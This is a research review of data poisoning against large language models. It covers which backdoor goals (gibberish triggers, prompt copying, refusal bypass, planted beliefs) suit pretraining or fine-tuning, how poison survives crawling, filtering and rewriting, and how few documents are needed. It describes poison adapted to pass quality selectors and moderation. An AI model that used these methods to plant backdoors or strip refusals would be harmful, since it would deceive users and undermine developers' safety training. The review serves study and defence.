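# Which data-poisoning goals suit pretraining and which suit fine-tuning

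## Training stages, attacker goals and their usual pairing

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker targeting a large language model plants text in that data, hoping to make the model, for example, print gibberish on cue, recommend one brand over its rival, repeat its confidential instructions or help with a request it ought to refuse. Developers train these models in several stages, each on its own data, and an attacker who can reach one stage often cannot reach another. Much of the literature therefore matches certain goals with pretraining, the first stage, and others with later stages.

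### How a developer trains a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Its command of language and most of its knowledge come from this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens at the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 22 trillion tokens for four of them. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning generated by software, usually another model.

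Both recipes then add a phase called midtraining, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Olmo 3 uses 100 billion tokens for this phase, and the largest K2-Horizon model uses about 1.9 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues' midtraining mix includes instruction data and worked reasoning, which resemble the material of later stages, so the boundary between pretraining and those stages is blurred.

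A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not dependably answer questions. Post-training, which covers everything between pretraining and release, turns it into an assistant. Alignment training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Developers mostly draw on three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts with the desired responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. It is also where the model learns the chat format that marks off the user's turns from its own.
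- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) uses prompts and a source of reward. The model writes its own answers, and training favours those that score well. The score comes from a learned judge of human preference, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

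The order of post-training stages varies. Olmo 3 runs SFT, then DPO, then RL with automatic checks. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model trained with SFT, then RL, then DPO. The smaller of its two versions also gets a final round of training to align it with a published charter of values. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers train separate specialists with RL, merge them into one model and finish with a round of SFT.

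### Who can tamper with each stage

Almost anyone can try to poison pretraining data, because almost anyone can publish on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the abilities of an ordinary web user, who has no access to the developer's code, data or model and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. The attacker therefore can't be sure that poisoned pages will end up in the training data. The developer can't check all of that data by reading it, because it contains trillions of tokens.

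Fewer people handle instruction and preference data than pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) write in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that direct access to this data allows more potent attacks, but that these are arguably less practical because companies often check their alignment datasets manually and curate them heavily. An adversary could still infiltrate the outside contractors from whom developers often buy fine-tuning data, according to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, though they note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of web poisoning. RL offers less text to tamper with, so the natural target is the human feedback used to train the reward model. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Rando and Tramèr that poisoned this feedback.

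A third group of attackers can act after a model is released. Many providers let customers upload examples and receive a copy of the model trained further on them. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments this way, on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. The customer may be an attacker who wants a model without its refusals, or a victim who has downloaded a dataset that someone else poisoned.

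The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of attacker access: poisoned datasets, uploads to a fine-tuning service, direct editing of the model's weights, and the sharing of adapters, which are small add-on files of weights that users merge into a model. The last two are attacks on the model itself and fall outside data poisoning.

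### What comes after the poison

Poison in pretraining data is mixed into an overwhelmingly clean corpus and must then survive SFT, DPO and perhaps RL, some of which aims specifically to reduce harmful behaviour. Poison in the developer's own instruction data goes through fewer later stages, and the number depends on the training recipe. In Olmo 3, poisoned SFT data would still be followed by DPO and RL. In the largest K2-Horizon model, an attacker could poison the final round of SFT, after which there is no further training.

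A customer's fine-tuning comes after all of this. Unless the provider adds a repair step, no alignment training follows, so the model behaves in use as it did when the fine-tuning job ended. A success rate measured right after fine-tuning therefore shows only that a model can learn a behaviour, while one measured at the end of a full alignment pipeline also shows that the behaviour survives training that may push against it.

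A customer fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests, so poison that targets refusal has to undo that behaviour. During pretraining the model has no trained refusal yet, so the poison can only prepare a behaviour that the developer will later train against. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat the time of an attack and whether the model has already had alignment training as separate dimensions.

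### Terms and measures

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input feature, its trigger, is present. Triggers in early work were nearly always odd strings of characters. Li and colleagues list long templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages, and prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because the model behaves normally for testers who do not know the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) breaks attacks down into the set of poisoned data points, the function that inserts the trigger, the resulting behaviour and the way the attack is deployed.

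Some poisoning attacks work without a trigger. A planted belief shows up whenever anyone asks about the subject. Li and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, their term for a general loosening or tightening of the model's refusals that needs no trigger.

The poison rate is the share of training data that is poisoned, and the poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples. The same count gives a lower rate when a model trains on more data. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, in models of different sizes. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for their 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on far more text. The count better reflects the attacker's effort, because the attacker has to write and place each document.

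Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. It depends heavily on the sampling rule, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 samples shows the behaviour. If each sample had an independent 5% chance of showing it, Pass@32 would be about 81%. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a deployed system meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, and they also publish single-sample rates. Souly and colleagues also measure clean accuracy, the share of normal responses when the trigger is absent, and near-trigger accuracy, the share of normal responses to inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it.

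Two further terms describe what happens to poison over time. Persistence, in the sense that Zhang and colleagues gave it, is a measurable difference from an unpoisoned model that remains after post-training. It is a yes-or-no matter, and a small effect can pass. Retention gives the size:

Retention = (poisoned − clean, after the stage) ÷ (poisoned − clean, before the stage)

Suppose that a poisoned model favours the attacker's brand in 90% of comparisons before SFT and 60% after, while an unpoisoned model favours it in 50% both times. The poison's effect falls from 40 percentage points to 10, so retention is 25%. Dividing 60 by 90 would give a misleading 67%, because an unpoisoned model would pick the attacker's brand half the time anyway. The unpoisoned model needs measuring both before and after SFT, since SFT can shift its preferences too.

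The measure comes from Graf and colleagues, whose smallest model kept about 40% of its poison effect through SFT (18.6 points above the clean model before, 7.4 after). It works only if the effect can be measured before SFT. Zhang and colleagues found most of their goals hard to score on a model that had not yet learned to hold a conversation. Hu and colleagues found that success rates were low after pretraining and rose with SFT, which would put retention above 100%. The 25% case also shows that an effect can persist despite heavy loss, so reporting only that it persisted gives little information.

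### The first side-by-side comparison

Zhang and colleagues, a group from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, were the first to take several attacker goals through pretraining and alignment under the same conditions. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, and sat at random positions. They trained separate models for each of four goals:

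- gibberish: the model answers with meaningless characters when the trigger is present;
- prompt copying: the trigger makes the model repeat the text that it was given, which might include private instructions;
- refusal bypass: the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests;
- planted beliefs: the model prefers one product to another, or gets a factual comparison wrong, with no trigger involved.

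The poisoned documents were sample conversations that showed the behaviour, a design known as demonstration poison. (Declaration poison instead states a fact or rule in ordinary prose, without showing the behaviour.) The conversations imitated the chat formats of five well-known models, but not the format the finished models would use, because a real attacker would not know it.

The alignment training used no poisoned data. The team ran SFT on two public datasets, one for general helpfulness and one for safety, after using a classifier to remove unsafe responses from the safety dataset. It then ran DPO on the same data. Of the four attacker goals, all but refusal bypass persisted through alignment.

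The training and poison budget are comparable across goals, but the measures of success are less so. Gibberish counts as a success when another model assigns the text a low enough probability. Prompt copying is scored by the percentage of tokens leaked, refusal bypass by a safety classifier, and belief by a comparison of probabilities. The results for each goal can be soundly compared with those of an unpoisoned model, but the design can't show, for example, that gibberish persisted twice as strongly as belief.

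Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the corpus. They cite an earlier estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the corpus, so poisoned Wikipedia text alone could account for up to roughly 0.27% of it.

The scale is a more serious limit. One hundred billion tokens is about 5% of the full Dolma run and tiny by today's standards. The largest K2-Horizon model trains on some 330 billion tokens in SFT alone. Every model size also got the same amount of text, whereas a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 7-billion-parameter model was undertrained (it needed 140 billion tokens) and the smallest got about eight times the recommended amount. Souly and colleagues criticise this choice, which means that differences between the sizes could come from the training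 as much as from the size. The pipeline also had no RL stage.

### The usual pairing

The common view of which goal suits which stage comes from several sources, including surveys and the split result in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. In their survey, Li and colleagues organise attacks on fine-tuning around backdoors and lost safety alignment, and set pretraining poisoning aside because it requires different resources and abilities from the attacker. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put harmful fine-tuning in its own category, next to data poisoning. The pairings below combine these sources, and "backdoored behaviour" there means a fuller course of action, such as writing insecure code in a certain context, rather than a fixed reaction.

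| Goal | Usual stage | Reason usually given |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger | Pretraining | The behaviour is simple, and clean alignment data never shows the trigger, so nothing corrects it |
| Prompt copying | Pretraining | Copying text is an innocuous skill that safety training does not target |
| Planted beliefs | Pretraining | Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, and anyone can repeat a claim on the web |
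| Refusal bypass | Fine-tuning | Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches the opposite; a customer's later fine-tuning has no such sequel |
| Backdoored behaviour | Fine-tuning | Complex behaviour needs direct examples in the right format, which takes access to instruction data |

Experiments published since 2024 have tested the pairing in each row, but the pairings are open to doubt even without those results. Some of the reasons for them concern what a model can learn and keep, while others concern what an attacker can reach, and a goal that nobody has yet planted in pretraining may only be untried there. Convenience has also influenced which goals researchers study at each stage. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for their main pretraining experiments because they could measure it without any fine-tuning, and studied refusal bypass in fine-tuning.

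Not all researchers keep to this pairing. Graf and colleagues list refusal bypass among the goals of an attacker who poisons web text. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining of a model that runs commands on a computer, planting a backdoored action, and report that it persisted through SFT, DPO and RL.

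## Which poisoned text gets past data selection

Poisoned text affects a model only if it reaches the training set, and most text on the web never does. Zhang and colleagues skipped data selection by inserting their poisoned documents straight into a finished corpus. An attacker on the open web has to get poisoned text past a crawler and a series of filters, which is much harder for some goals than for others.

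### From web page to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers process it in broadly similar steps:

- Text extraction strips out menus and scripts and keeps the plain text.
- Rule-based filters remove pages from blocked addresses, very short or very long pages, pages with too few letters and digits, and pages that repeat themselves a lot.
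- A language filter keeps pages that a classifier judges to be in English, or whatever language the developer wants.
- Deduplication removes copies, either of whole pages or of single paragraphs.
- A quality filter scores each remaining page with a small trained classifier and removes the low scorers.
- Some developers then have a language model rephrase noisy pages into cleaner prose, a step known as synthetic rewriting.

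The order of the selection steps varies, partly to save computing. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the open pipeline DCLM runs its quality model last, when there is much less text to score, because that step takes the most computing.

Data selection removes most web documents. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and ended with 38.7 billion, and the rule-based filters alone removed 76% of the pool. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which documents the corpus that Zhang and colleagues sampled, reports that language filtering and a first round of deduplication removed 84.2% of the data by size, before any quality filter ran. These steps remove most of an attacker's planted pages, but they remove most other pages too. The filters look for the wrong language, leftover page clutter and bad writing, and nobody designed them to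 find poison.

### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues devised a method called HalfLife to estimate how often planted text would survive all this. They applied it to reader comments, which let a stranger add text to somebody else's web page. The estimate is a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

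P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages that an outsider could add text to. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

P(captured) is the share of planted comments still present after crawling and text extraction, 71.9%.

P(not filtered) is the share of those that then pass the filters. They used the Olmo 3 pipeline, whose rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages. The English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both, so 5.5% of the original pages remained. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

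The result is about 0.13% of crawled documents, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues took archived pages, replaced the real comments with short question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through extraction and filtering. They posted nothing on live websites and tested posting only on copies of common website software that they ran themselves.

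The filters' decisions seem to have depended much more on the host page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, not far above the 5.5% for poisoned ones. The English filter's 40.4% pass rate is also close to the roughly 38% of ordinary crawl text (by size) that Soldaini and colleagues kept at the same step. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, but survival did not rise significantly.

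The 0.13% is best read as an upper bound, since an attacker would reach it only by commenting on every page that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues counted pages by platform and found that 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comments (23%) allowed posting without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. An attacker could open accounts, but site owners also filter spam and moderate comments, and the researchers acknowledge that these protections don't show up in a crawled page.

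The 0.13% is also a share of documents, while Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% poison rate is a share of tokens. A web document in Dolma averages about 516 words, so one 37.5-word comment makes up about 7% of it. If each affected page carried one comment, 0.13% of documents would be roughly 0.01% of the text, a tenth of Zhang and colleagues' rate.

The attack looks more practical when measured by the number of documents. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to implant a trigger that makes a model output gibberish. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a corpus, even if pages were less likely to be included than they measured. They think automated posting could achieve this. All of this rests on one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

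The same analysis ruled out online advertising, which also lets outsiders put content on pages they don't own. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and no slot contained a text advert. When they fetched 10,000 pages again with a full browser, most slots filled, but mainly with separate embedded frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. P(captured) for adverts is therefore close to zero.

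### How much of a corpus is Wikipedia?

Before HalfLife, the main argument that an attacker could poison a meaningful share of a corpus relied on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explained in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that dataset builders use periodic snapshots. A bad edit that is live when the snapshot copies the page stays in the dataset even after volunteers correct the page. Zhang and colleagues' figure for the share of the corpus an attacker could poison, 0.27%, combines that paper's estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the corpus.

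The 4.3% figure for Wikipedia's share is almost certainly wrong. Soldaini and colleagues list Wikipedia and Wikibooks at 4.3 billion tokens out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Zhang and colleagues may have read the billions as a percentage. They do point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, but reaching 4.3% would take about thirty copies of it. With the corrected share, tampering with Wikipedia reaches 0.14% × 6.5%, or about 0.009% of the corpus. That is about a thirtieth of the original claim and a tenth of the poison rate that claim was meant to justify.

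Poisoned Wikipedia text could make up even less of newer corpora. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. These are again shares of documents, not tokens, but the two shares were nearly identical in the original Dolma, so the unit probably matters little. Wikipedia's share has fallen for years as corpora have grown. Carlini and colleagues report that it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, and 1.5% of those in the Pile, a 2020 corpus.

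A tiny share can still be many documents. Dolma contains 6.2 million encyclopedic documents, and 6.5% of them is about 400,000. The corrected arithmetic undermines the claim that Wikipedia alone could supply a poison rate of 0.1%, but Wikipedia could still supply enough documents for any goal that needs only a few hundred.

### What the filters do to each goal

Zhang and colleagues discussed which of their four kinds of poison a filter might catch, but they did not run any filters. A perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns very low probability, could detect gibberish. A toxicity filter could detect some of the harmful conversations in refusal-bypass poison. They expected prompt copying and planted beliefs to get past most filters, since both are ordinary English without the stray formatting that filters target.

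Such a filter helps only if the developer runs it on the poisoned data. Soldaini and colleagues chose rules over model-based scoring for Dolma's quality filter. They ran classifiers for hateful and sexual content on web text, sentence by sentence, but Zhang and colleagues note that Dolma's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

To test synthetic rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted poison for each of Zhang and colleagues' four goals in 257 to 310 pages that had already passed every quality filter. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, rephrase each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

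| Goal | Filter that might catch it, as Zhang and colleagues argue | Share of poison left after rewriting, as Graf and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger | Perplexity filter | 1.2% |
| Prompt copying | Probably none | 1.0% |
| Refusal bypass | Toxicity filter, in some cases | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the harmful answer |
| Planted beliefs | Probably none | 65.3% |

Rewriting changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. Random characters have no meaning to keep, and a verbatim repetition is no longer verbatim once a model has paraphrased it. About two thirds of the claims that one carmaker is better than another survived, because a paraphrase can still make the same claim. In refusal-bypass poison, most of the harmful answers survived, but the trigger usually did not. A backdoor needs both in the same document, so what remained was mostly ordinary harmful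 text.

Rewriting nearly wipes out gibberish and prompt copying, which depend on exact strings, but leaves planted beliefs mostly intact, even though all three are usually grouped together as goals that suit pretraining. Zhang and colleagues had expected prompt copying to pass. Graf and colleagues gave this difference as their reason for using belief poison when they went on to train models.

This protection has limits. The test used one rewriting model, one instruction and about 300 pages per goal. With a survival rate of 1.2%, an attacker needs about eighty times as many gibberish documents for the same number to remain, which is hard but not impossible. Rewriting also protects only the text that a developer rewrites, and even in the K2-Horizon corpus, more than half of the text is not synthetic.

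### Quality scores and moderation for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a developer to score every example. In quality-based selection, a model typically rates writing quality or educational value, and the developer trains only on the top-rated examples. Many developers also run a moderation model that labels examples as safe or unsafe. Studies of poisoned fine-tuning have usually assumed that all of the poison gets through selection.

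Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 1,900 benign ones from Dolly, a public set of human-written instructions and answers. They then scored the examples for quality with a model called DataMan and removed the lowest-scoring ones, anywhere from none to 90% of the mixture. They fine-tuned three chat models on what was left, asked each one 330 harmful questions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

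They compared several kinds of poison. One was openly harmful requests with compliant answers. Two baselines from earlier work used ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. The team's own poison was altered to score well with the selector while still weakening refusals, and it came in two versions, one made from harmful examples and one from benign ones. The table gives harm scores for clean data, the openly harmful poison and the altered harmful examples.

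| Model | Poison in the data | Harm score, no selection | Harm score, 90% of data removed | Poison kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 2.25 | 1.65 | – |
| | Openly harmful | 4.42 | 1.87 | 0% |
| | Altered | 2.55 | 3.30 | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2.74 | 1.73 | – |
| | Openly harmful | 4.64 | 1.69 | 0% |
| | Altered | 3.94 | 4.01 | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 2.20 | 1.69 | – |
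| | Openly harmful | 4.36 | 1.69 | 0% |
| | Altered | 3.42 | 3.43 | 92% |

Selection removes most openly harmful poison. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of the data removed 70 of the 100 poisoned examples, and dropping 30% removed 94. But when the poison was adapted to the selector, selection made Llama 2 more harmful. Without selection, the poisoned model scored 2.55 for harmfulness, compared with 2.25 for a model trained on clean data. After the strictest selection, the scores were 3.30 and 1.65. The selector had discarded mostly clean examples, so a 90% cut left about 200 of the 2,000 examples, 91 of them poisoned, and raised the poison rate from 5% to about 45%.

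Small differences in these scores mean little. Fine-tuning on clean data alone raised Llama 2's score from 1.13 to 2.25. At the strictest setting, the openly harmful set scored 1.87 against 1.65 for the clean set, even though none of its poison was left. Given differences of that size, the altered version that started from benign examples had no dependable effect. On Qwen2 it scored 1.63 after the strictest selection, slightly below clean data. The two baselines of ordinary-looking examples kept only 12% to 39% of their poison at that setting and also scored close to clean data. Scores also vary with the judge, as five judge models gave one set of answers average ratings between 3.17 and 3.58.

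The altered poison also passed two quality scorers other than DataMan much more often than the openly harmful poison did. It also affected a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 2.93 after fine-tuning on the most strictly selected data, up from 1.11 before fine-tuning, though there was no clean-data comparison at that size. Moderation did little better than selection against the altered poison. The moderation model Llama Guard labelled only seven of the 100 altered examples unsafe, compared with 87 of the 100 openly harmful ones.

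### Rewriting fine-tuning data

Another defence is to rewrite every example instead of choosing which ones to keep. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite a whole fine-tuning set before training to remove malicious content. For each example, their method gives the model three similar examples from a trusted benign dataset to imitate. They tested it against five known backdoor attacks, using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

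Without any defence, attack success averaged 74.6% across the models and attacks. Rewriting with benign examples reduced it to 30.7%, rewriting without them to 40.2%, and plain paraphrasing with no safety instruction to 41.0%. Defences that act during or after training reduced it less. CROW, which changes the training procedure, left it at 68.6%, and CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the model writes, left it at 49.0%, though CleanGen narrowly beat rewriting on one of the four models.

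These figures come from training sets that were half poisoned (400 of 800 examples), a far higher rate than Li, Chen and colleagues used. Halloran and Bhatt also count any triggered prompt that the model doesn't refuse as a success and report no rate for models fine-tuned on clean data, so some of the remaining 30.7% may not come from the poison. Their experimental comparison is better evidence than their theorem that benign examples make a safe rewrite more likely. The proof assumes that the retrieved examples are more probable when the rewriter is in a "benign" state than in a "malicious" one, and the conclusion then follows almost directly from Bayes' rule.

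Halloran and Bhatt also fine-tuned models on poison without a trigger, using 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. This made the models more compliant with harmful requests in general, raising average attack success on a standard set of 323 such requests from 13% to 69%. Rewriting with benign examples cut this to 31%, but paraphrasing cut it only to 62%. Similarly, Graf and colleagues found that paraphrasing web text broke triggers but left most harmful content in place. Poison that already reads as harmless should be even harder for a rewriter to clean, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test planted beliefs or examples adapted to pass selection.

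For one attack on the 8-billion-parameter model, rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen took 33.7 minutes. After training on a rewritten version of a clean instruction dataset, models' average scores on seven general benchmarks stayed level or rose by up to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

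## Gibberish and prompt-copying triggers planted in pretraining

Rewriting web pages destroys nearly all gibberish and prompt-copying poison, but developers leave much of their training text unrewritten. When the poison does get into the training data, the evidence that it works is stronger for gibberish than for any other goal researchers have planted in pretraining. The evidence for prompt copying comes mostly from one experiment.

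### Gibberish on cue

Researchers usually call a gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, after the attacks that knock websites offline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might use one to protect its copyright. Chatbots often look up web pages to answer questions, so a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to make a chatbot that retrieves them produce gibberish instead of a summary. A saboteur could also put the trigger on pages that a company's chatbot relies on.

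*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers several efforts by opponents of AI to spoil training data with published text, including Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds faulty text to AI crawlers. In one audit, the filters behind FineWeb, a large open web corpus, kept 27 of the 158 Poison Fountain documents, and 23 of those 27 were defective. Poison Fountain aims to damage models generally, whereas a gibberish backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger.

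The usual test for nonsense is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A judge model reads the text and works out how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was over 100, which means that the typical token had a probability below 1%. This catches random characters reliably, but a useless answer that repeats one phrase over and over would still pass as normal, because repetition is easy to predict.

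After SFT and DPO on clean data, models pretrained on data with 0.1% poison wrote gibberish in up to 100% of their answers when the trigger followed the test instruction. Without the trigger, they wrote no more gibberish than unpoisoned models, and their scores on general benchmarks were not significantly different.

The team then pretrained all five model sizes again with less poison, but only for gibberish, which they had picked as their most potent attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear after alignment training at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, probably thousands of documents, since each poisoned document was a short chat.

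### Copying the prompt

Companies that build products on a language model often place hidden instructions ahead of the user's message, and these may contain trade secrets or private data that a prompt-copying trigger could expose. Zhang and colleagues scored leakage with a measure called ROUGE-L:

Leakage = length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and answer ÷ length of prompt

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. If 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt appear in the same order in the answer, leakage is 80%. An unrelated answer usually scores a little above zero because English texts share words such as "the" and "of". A real attacker can ask many times, so the team also recorded the highest leakage among ten answers to each instruction.

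They compared the trigger with a handwritten prompt from earlier work that tries to persuade a model to reveal its instructions, which they used on unpoisoned models. This is a sensible baseline because poisoning is only worthwhile if it works better than asking. In the smallest model, with 604 million parameters, the trigger extracted slightly less than the handwritten prompt. In larger models it extracted more, and its success grew faster than the handwritten prompt's as the attacker sampled more answers.

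Leakage also grew with model size. The team suggest that larger models may pick up patterns such as backdoors more readily during pretraining. Larger models are probably also better at copying long passages exactly, which may explain part of the growth. The team saw no clear pattern with size for the other three goals, which they think may be because their models were not fully trained.

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned the behaviour before any alignment training. In one sample it repeated a 50-token prompt exactly, and it had memorised the chat formats in the poison.

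The team tested prompt copying on ordinary task instructions in the user's own message, so the results do not show how well the trigger extracts the hidden instructions that come before that message, which is the theft that would worry a company. The team also tested prompt copying only at the 0.1% rate, so the results do not show how few documents it needs.

### Why 250 documents were enough

If an attack must poison at least 0.001% of the training data, an attacker would need 59 million tokens to poison Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token run, but if the attack needs a fixed number of tokens, the one million behind the 0.001% figure would be enough.

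Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Eight combinations of model and corpus size, three poison counts and three random seeds gave 72 models.

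To test a model, they gave it 300 excerpts of ordinary text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted an increase above 50 as noticeable degradation. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack still worked on the largest model, where the poison was about 22 times more dilute.

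Anthropic's account of the study plots perplexity against the number of poisoned documents a model has seen so far, which helps explain why 100 were too few. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger has little effect until the model has seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity climbs steeply. In the smaller models, perplexity starts to climb somewhere between 100 and 250. A run with 100 documents ends before the climb begins. With 500 documents, the models reach that point about a quarter of the way through training.

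The count is not quite constant. With 250 documents, the smallest model began to respond about three quarters of the way through training and ended with an increase of around 240, roughly half that of the larger models. It seems to have only just passed the threshold.

In the runs on half and double the usual data, the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same, and perplexity rose after about the same number of poisoned documents. A simple explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it teaches the model little about what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models see more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also learn from fewer examples. These effects might cancel, but that would not explain the runs in which model size did not change.

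None of the 72 models went through alignment training. The team say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they add in their ethics statement that they demonstrated no successful end-to-end attack. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that planted behaviour survives SFT and DPO. For gibberish, the only evidence of such survival comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used more poison.

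| Study | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Alignment training | Did the trigger produce gibberish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | 0.1% | SFT and DPO | Yes, in up to 100% of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | 0.001% | SFT and DPO | Yes, clearly |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.0001% | SFT and DPO | Not clearly |
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 (250 documents) | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | None | Yes, at every size |
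| Souly and colleagues | 168,000 (100 documents) | 0.00006% to 0.0014% | None | No, at any size |

The two studies' thresholds agree quite well when measured in tokens. One study puts the threshold between 100,000 and a million tokens, and the other between 168,000 and 420,000. But Souly and colleagues built all their poisoned documents to the same design, so their runs can't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. No one has yet demonstrated an attack that uses 250 documents and also survives alignment training.

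### A trigger that switches the language

To make a model produce gibberish, the poison only has to make its output incoherent. Souly and colleagues therefore also planted a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German, which requires its output to stay coherent. For this they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from many points in training. This let them resume pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway checkpoint with poison added, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

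The researchers varied how much of each batch (the group of text sequences a model processes before each update) was poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared. Success depended on the number of poisoned sequences the model had seen, largely regardless of how much clean text came in between, though the model needed more poisoned sequences when they were packed densely into a few batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour, which would also help explain why the gibberish runs had a threshold.

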